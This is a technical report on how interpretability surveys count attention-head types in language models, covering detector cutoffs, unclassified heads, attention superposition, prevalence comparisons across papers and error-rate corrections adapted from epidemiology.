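Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that is a good example of a missing type. They wrote 185 sentences stating that five cities are all in one country, although one is elsewhere. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. Before the head acts, a country's vector tends to resemble those of its own cities (average cosine 0.17). After the head applies its query and key matrices, the average cosine is −0.47 for the country's own cities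 and about zero for other cities, so the head attends less to cities in that country.

A detector for this behaviour would be easy to build, but it would explain only part of what the head does. Some of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text don't involve places, and others involve only places from the same region. Labelling the head would raise coverage by one head without showing how much of its behaviour the label describes.

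Scores from new detectors also need a fair baseline. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for BERT heads that link a word such as "agitated" to the person it describes, and found two with average scores of 0.20 and 0.21. They note that both scores are above the 99th percentile for all heads, which is not very informative because the top two of 144 heads will be near that percentile on any measure. An even share of attention is a better baseline. The sentences had at most 12 tokens, so that share would be about 0.07 with BERT's two markers included (own calculation). This comparison is still generous to the heads, because the score takes the highest attention weight among the linked pairs in each sentence. Kovaleva and colleagues call the evidence limited.

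A survey can miss a head type that its suite includes because of the inputs it uses. A score based on the weights of head 8.11 in GPT-2 small predicts that it copies 88% of names. When Elhelo and Geva gave the model "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head promoted that name only 23% of the time. The figure rose to 92% with a prompt that listed names next to copies of themselves. Someone using only the first prompt might have concluded that the head rarely copies names. Weight-based scores can help by identifying heads to test on a wider range of inputs.

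#### Outputs that don't translate into tokens

GPT-4o described a pattern for 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers of the two models, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest that early heads compute general-purpose features for later layers to use, and that these features may not correspond to words. They also note that pairs of tokens can't express information about position, which some early heads in GPT-2 small encode.

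This doesn't explain the low coverage in the last layers, where a head's output goes almost directly into the logits. Coverage may be low there because the pipeline lists only the tokens a head promotes, so a head that mainly suppresses tokens may seem to have no pattern. Suppression is common enough for this to matter. Across the models that Elhelo and Geva studied, 20% to 36% of the heads labelled with preset relations suppress at least one of those relations. Listing the most suppressed tokens as well, an extension they suggest, would test this explanation.

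Token-based detectors can similarly miss what a head reads, because a token's position may hold information copied from elsewhere in the text. The head that avoids matching cities also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

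#### Near misses and inactive heads

Llama-3.1 8B has no labelled heads for the relation between an object and its category, such as tiger and animal. The best head's score rounds to 15% but is just below the 15% cutoff. With 62 pairs in the test, that head must have got 9 right, and one more would have put it above the cutoff (own calculation). Removing the 34 heads that scored above zero lowered accuracy on the relation from 74% to 66%, while removing random heads gave 75%. Some of these unlabelled heads evidently contribute to the task.

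Lowering the cutoff can label more heads without explaining much of their attention. The two unclassified heads among Xu's top 30 in GPT-2 124M scored 11× to 13×, below the 30× cutoff. A cutoff of 10× would label both, but each puts only 4% to 5% of its attention on the best-matching target (own calculation).

Near misses are rare when the scores form two separate groups. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) measured attention to the first token for all 384 heads of BLOOM-1b7, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Most heads gave that token either almost no attention or more than 80%. The paper's 50% cutoff for attention sinks falls in the gap between these groups. The paper calls the 242 heads below the cutoff with no other problem "healthy", but a head can be healthy in this sense without anyone knowing what it does.

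A suite with a first-token or delimiter detector will label many inactive heads, while a suite without one will leave them unclassified. Pande and colleagues found that attention to BERT's separator marker fell in the final layers after training on specific tasks. They take this as evidence that heads attend to the separator when they are inactive. If that is right, much of the 91% coverage in BERT comes from heads that are often inactive.

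In BLOOM-1b7, three heads give the first token more than 95% of their attention. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* calls these heads dead, although attention alone can't show that they are.

### Computation spread across several heads

Some behaviours may be spread across several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. Each head would then seem to have an unclear or different function, and only the group would have a recognisable one.

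The best evidence so far is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a network of 100,000 simple features to imitate an attention layer of an 18-layer language model. Each feature detects something at one position and moves the information to another, which can be determined by a weighted mixture of the attention patterns of all the layer's heads. They then trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head's pattern.

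The restricted version typically needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues call the work preliminary and consider this result moderate evidence for attention superposition.

We should expect some gap, because the flexible version can do everything the restricted one can. Redundancy between heads could widen the gap. If two induction heads copy the same token, one flexible feature can describe both, while the restricted version may need a feature for each. Each head would still be easy to interpret on its own.

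The same problem affects their evidence for computation spread across layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of two layers that contain clear induction heads. For the same error, one autoencoder trained on both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. However, both layers read from the same residual stream, so the shared autoencoder may need fewer features just because both layers contain some of the same information.

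More recently, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still suspect some behaviours are spread across heads but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They don't count the heads that work together to decide where to break a line, because each of those can be understood on its own. A convincing example would be a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. They suggest looking for one in the weaker activations of heads that seem well understood. If such cases exist, even a correctly labelled head could contribute to a computation that no survey of individual heads would find.

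## Do prevalence figures describe the model or the detectors?

With Xu's 50× cutoff, 2% of the heads in Pythia 1B are induction heads. Balogh's count for GPT-2 small works out at 11%. It is tempting to conclude that induction heads are about five times as common in GPT-2 small, but there is an argument against comparing the two figures:

1. The number of heads that get a label depends on the cutoff, the inputs, the list of types and the rule for heads that fit several types.
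2. Surveys differ in all four.
3. A difference between two surveys may therefore come from their detectors and not from the models, so bare percentages from different surveys are not comparable.

A defender of prevalence figures can reply that some counts do describe the model, because they stay the same whatever reasonable choices the researcher makes.

### Counts that survive a change of detector

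A wide gap in the scores makes the exact cutoff within it unimportant. When Balogh looked for heads that detect repeated tokens in GPT-2 small, four heads scored between 51× and 146×, and the next highest scored 2.7×. Balogh used a cutoff of 3×, but any cutoff from 3× to 50× would have selected the same four heads.

A high cutoff can also make the choice of labelling rule unimportant. A head's attention weights sum to one, so it cannot give more than half its attention to each of two targets. If every type has its own target and the cutoff is above 50% of attention, no head can qualify for two types. A best-class rule and an all-classes rule then give the same labels, and adding a detector cannot change existing labels.

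To illustrate such a count, the table converts the four highest previous-token scores that Xu lists for each model into shares of attention on the preceding token, using the measured baseline inferred earlier (own calculation).

| Model | Highest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 99.9997% | 99.98% | 75% | 59% |
| OLMo 1B | 98% | 72% | 66% | 48% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 95% | 90% | 89% | 70% |

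Any cutoff from 76% to 99% gives two previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, and any cutoff from 73% to 97% gives one in OLMo, so these counts describe the models, at least on Xu's inputs. OLMoE's count depends on the cutoff, with three such heads at 80% and one at 92%. Pythia 1B appears to be an exception to Xu's suggestion, based on three smaller models, that every model has exactly one head with an extreme previous-token score.

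The choice of inputs is harder to rule out, because nobody can test every kind of text. One of Balogh's four labelled heads originally scored 19 times as high as the fifth-ranked head, but it still lost its label when Balogh held the input length fixed.

A count can also stay the same while the heads counted change. Three studies have each listed three heads in GPT-2 small that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Wang, Variengien and colleagues made the original list of duplicate-token heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* recomputed the scores and replaced one head on that list. Balogh's list comes from the new test for repeated tokens.

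| Head | Wang, Variengien and colleagues | *Measuring Affinity* | Balogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Layer 0, head 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Layer 0, head 10 | yes | no | no |
| Layer 1, head 11 | no | no | yes |
| Layer 3, head 0 | yes | yes | removed after a control |

All three lists give a prevalence of 2.1%, but only one head is on all of them, so a survey that reports only the percentage hides their disagreement. Balogh regards the heads on the third list as a new type because they respond to repeated words of any kind, while heads known only as duplicate-token heads respond less consistently to words other than names. Whether GPT-2 small has one type of head here or two depends partly on how finely we divide the behaviour.

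### Comparisons with different and identical detectors

Published surveys do differ as much as the argument assumes. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that 43 of 784 heads (5.5%) in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, are functionally critical on a set of synthetic images. It scores each head by the effect of ablating it and uses a cutoff of 0.05. To study visual processing, it then keeps only the critical heads that give more than 40% of their attention to the image. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) ranks the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by their importance for eight functions, including retrieval, logic and mathematics. For each function, it counts the heads that come before the point where the ranked scores level off, so the cutoff varies even within that study.

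*Cognitive Mirrors* concludes that each function relies on a small number of heads in models of different designs and sizes. Other surveys also report small percentages, but this similarity is weak evidence of a general rule, because a cutoff at the bend in the curve of scores will always select a few heads if a few scores are much higher than the rest.

When one researcher applies the same detectors to several models, as Xu does, the surveys do not differ in all four choices, and differences between the results can reflect differences between the models. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu reports that OLMo 1B's share of first-token heads rose from 7.4% after 117 billion training tokens to 70.3% after 264 billion. The cutoff and inputs were the same at both points, so the change must have come from the weights.

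The same detector should also give the same results when applied twice to the same model, but Xu's published figures differ slightly. Xu gives another set of first-token shares in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. Both papers describe heads at the end of training and use a 30× cutoff. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Model | *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* | *Pattern Selectivity* | Difference in heads |
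|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | not given | 43.1% | |
| Pythia 410M | not given | 58.1% | |
| Pythia 1B | 57.8% | 53.9% | 5 |
| OLMo 1B | 80.9% | 78.1% | 7 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 75.8% | 68.0% | 20 |

Neither paper explains the differences. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* also lists Pythia 410M among the models where at least 70% of heads are first-token heads, but the table gives 58.1%.

Both papers rank the three larger models in the same order, so the finding that OLMo has the most first-token heads and Pythia 1B the fewest looks reliable. The size of the gaps is less certain. OLMo exceeds OLMoE by 10 percentage points in one paper and by 5 in the other. Xu attributes this gap to the mixture-of-experts design and describes it as about 10 points even in the paper whose figures give 5.

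The cause is probably a difference in procedure between the two papers, not random variation in the test. When Xu continued training GPT-2 124M on a different collection of web text, its first-token share was 20.1% both before and after, and the same five heads scored above 50× for induction. The model was unlikely to change much, because the two collections are similar and the extra training was short, but a noisy test would still have given different results. Until someone identifies the difference in procedure, a gap of a few percentage points between models in different papers is too small to interpret, even if the papers describe the same method.

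### Does a fixed share of heads do specialised work?

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu makes the bolder claim that 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work regardless of model size. The counts are 28 of 144 heads in GPT-2 124M, 27 of 144 in Pythia 160M and 65 of 384 in Pythia 410M. Xu describes this as an eightfold range of sizes, but the largest model has only 3.3 times as many parameters as the smallest.

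Xu tested only the top 20.8% of heads in each model, so the reported share of labelled heads could not have been higher than that. The share is 20.8% multiplied by the fraction of tested heads that received a label, and any fraction from 82% to 91% gives a result between 17% and 19%. A truly constant share would be a fact about how transformers develop, but the cutoff could make the share look nearly constant even if the labelled fraction varied.

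Testing fewer heads gives a lower share of labelled heads. In Pythia 410M, 7% of all heads get a label if one tests the top 30, 12% if one tests the top 50, and 17% if one tests the top 80 (own calculation from Xu's figures). Xu chose 80 to match the proportion tested in the smaller models. For new models, Xu recommends selecting about 18% of heads, based on the 17–19% result. Anyone who follows this advice and labels only those heads will find at most about 18% of the model's heads to be specialised.

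The table shows how two other ways of counting affect the claim (own calculation). The third column leaves out first-token heads, on the view that a head attending to an attention sink is not doing specialised work. The last column reflects the opposite view and adds all the first-token heads outside the tested group.

| Model | Share Xu reports | Without first-token heads | Whole model, including all first-token heads |
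|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 19.4% | 19% | at least 40% |
| Pythia 160M | 18.8% | 15% | at least 58% |
| Pythia 410M | 16.9% | 12% | at least 70% |

The share therefore falls, stays roughly level or rises with model size, depending on how one treats first-token heads. The figures in the last column are minimums because the untested heads may also include other types. GPT-2 124M was trained on different text, so size alone may not explain the trends.

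Xu also reports that 18.1% of all heads in Pythia 160M and 18.5% in Pythia 410M have an induction score above the 99th percentile for random targets. Xu argues that getting the same percentage from two distinct procedures is strong evidence of a structural property.

However, the procedures count different things, so their similar totals don't confirm each other. One counts heads with a clear pattern of any of six types, and the other counts heads with at least a slight tendency towards induction. In Pythia 410M, only one of the 65 labelled heads has induction as its best type, while 71 heads pass the induction test. The two groups could have no heads in common, since their sizes add up to only 136 and the model has 384 heads (own calculation).

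The percentage also varies in the larger models, from 4.7% in OLMo to 27.3% in OLMoE. Within one model, Pythia 1B, Xu found 20, 33, 33, 43 and 33 heads above the null at five points in training, or between 16% and 34% of the total. The count rose to 43 when the null's 99th percentile fell from 2.08× to 1.45×, so the lower cutoff may explain part of the increase.

Xu accepts that the share is not universal and limits the claim to models of the same family and scale, although the paper's abstract omits that limit. Family alone does not determine the share, because Pythia 1B, at 25.8%, differs from the two smaller Pythia models. The claim therefore rests on a similarity between two models on one test.

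### Correcting a count for detector errors

Epidemiologists have a standard way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test detects, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. The positive results are a mixture of true cases and false alarms:

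observed prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives the correction:

true prevalence = (observed prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Xu's 50× cutoff labels 11 of the 384 heads in Pythia 410M as induction heads, an observed prevalence of 2.86%. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the detector has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

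true prevalence = (0.0286 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0098

If about 4 of a model's 384 heads are induction heads, a detector with 98% specificity would wrongly label 2% of the other 380 or so, which is seven or eight heads. Only three or four of the 11 heads it labeled as induction heads would be correctly labeled.

The answer depends mainly on specificity, as the table shows (own calculation).

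| Specificity | Estimated induction heads at 90% sensitivity | At 50% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 10 | 18 |
| 99% | 8 | 15 |
| 98% | 4 | 7 |
| 97% | below zero | below zero |

A negative result means that the assumed error rates can't be right. With a specificity of 97%, the detector would be expected to label more than 11 heads as induction heads even if the model had none. Chance also affects the estimate in a model with only 384 heads. If errors are independent, the estimate of 4 heads has a standard error of about 3, even with exactly known error rates (own calculation).

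For first-token heads, a common type, the same 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity raise the corrected count in Pythia 410M from 223 to about 245, because the detector misses more heads than it falsely labels. The correction also raises the number of first-token heads per induction head from 20 to 65 (own calculation). Detectors with identical error rates can therefore badly distort the ratio between a rare type and a common one.

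### Why nobody knows the error rates

The random-target test described earlier suggests that the 50× cutoff has a specificity of 99% to 99.8% in Pythia 1B. If that held for Pythia 410M and sensitivity was 90%, the corrected count would be between 8 and 11 (own calculation). But the test measures how often heads attend strongly to a random position, so it would not show how often they attend to the induction target for reasons other than induction.

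Measuring the error rates properly requires many heads whose true types are already known. Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of the uncertainty came from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people known not to have HIV. Showing with 95% confidence that a head detector has a specificity of at least 99% would take about 300 heads known not to belong to the type, all classified correctly (own calculation), which is more than twice the 144 heads in GPT-2 small.

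Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, discuss what to do when no perfect test exists. A single test gives one observed number for three unknowns (prevalence, sensitivity and specificity). Using more tests can help. Three tests on the same group have eight possible patterns of results and so give seven independent counts, enough to estimate prevalence and each test's two error rates.

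The method requires the tests' errors to be independent, but induction detectors that all use attention on repeated tokens would tend to make the same mistakes. A researcher could instead combine an attention score, a weight-based score and an ablation test. However, the first measures whether a head shows the pattern, the second whether it performs the function, and the third whether it is needed for the task, so they do not all test for the same condition.

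A detector's sensitivity depends on which of these meanings one chooses. In OLMoE, a head in layer 6 had an induction score of 156× early in training but later became a duplicate-token head with an induction score of 1×. Yet when Xu removed it from the finished model, accuracy on repeated pairs fell by 3.1 percentage points, far more than when Xu removed random heads from the same layer. Removing a duplicate-token head in layer 3 has a similar effect.

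If induction heads are the heads a model needs for induction, the 50× detector finds at most four in OLMoE and misses at least these two, so its sensitivity is at most 67% (own calculation). If they are instead the heads that show the attention pattern, the detector has missed nothing here. The first definition is very broad, since it would include previous-token heads.

### Judging a detector by labels made with head scores

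Researchers sometimes use published labels as the correct answers. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* does this to compare several methods for finding related heads from their weights. It starts with the labels of Wang, Variengien and colleagues and adds previous-token and induction labels for unlabelled heads that rank among the top ten on an attention score. It treats the resulting 36 heads as correct answers and the other 108 as wrong ones.

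The paper can use labels based on attention scores without circularity because its methods compare weights and don't use those scores. Judging an attention-based induction detector by the same labels would be circular. The detector would agree with them largely because a similar score had produced them.

When the error rates come from the same heads as the count, the correction formula always returns the number of heads in the reference labels. For example, the labels in *Measuring Affinity* include six induction heads in GPT-2 small, whereas Balogh counts 16. Suppose that the six are correct and that Balogh's 16 include all of them. Balogh's test then has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92.8%, because it wrongly labels 10 of the other 138 heads. With these rates, the formula reduces Balogh's count from 16 to six (own calculation).

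Reference labels can also make a good detector look bad. *Measuring Affinity* gives each head one label, but reports that one head labelled as a negative name mover also has a high induction score. An induction detector that picked it out would get no credit. Another head, in layer 4, had no label but stood out in the paper's analysis because its weights were closely related to those of many other heads. Further tests showed that it attends mainly to the current token, and it counted as a wrong answer only because the original list had no such type.

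One way to avoid borrowed labels is to build a model whose workings are known. Tracr, a tool described in *InterpBench* (2024), converts a written program into a transformer. *InterpBench* describes these models as too unrealistic for testing interpretability methods, so it trains transformers to follow a known circuit while keeping their weights similar to those of ordinary models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that the tasks in such collections are relatively simple because people design the circuits by hand.

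A detector's error rates in a built model may not apply to an ordinary one. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) raises this concern about Tracr, and Lewis and Torgerson warn more generally that a test's accuracy depends on the population. For example, a built model may have few heads that divide their attention between the first token and an induction target, which are the heads a detector is most likely to misclassify. Built models are still useful for catching bad detectors, since a detector that fails on a simple known circuit is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

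### What a survey needs to report

When error rates are unknown, scores are the most useful thing a survey can publish. A table with one row per head and one column per type would have only 2,304 entries for Pythia 410M and Xu's six types. Readers could apply any cutoff or labelling rule to the scores, and could compare two surveys with similar inputs under the same rules. The table would also identify the heads, so readers could see disagreements like the one over duplicate-token heads.

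The paper should give counts at several cutoffs and the number of heads expected to pass by chance. Xu's work on Pythia 1B comes close to this for induction, with counts at several cutoffs and a null for comparison. Those counts are much more informative than "2% of heads" because they show that the model has a few strong induction heads and many weak ones, with no obvious boundary between them.

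A survey can show whether its labels depend on the inputs only by testing a second set, however thoroughly it describes the first. It should report how many heads keep their labels as well as the two totals, since different heads could produce the same total. If the first set consists of random tokens, ordinary text is a good second set. Xu acknowledges using one fixed set of inputs and not systematically testing how that choice affects the results for the larger models.

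A survey should apply all its detectors to every head and report the share left unclassified along with its list of types. If it tests only some heads, it should count the rest as untested, not unclassified. For GPT-2 124M, that would have meant reporting 28 labelled heads, 2 unclassified and 114 untested instead of the 19.4%.
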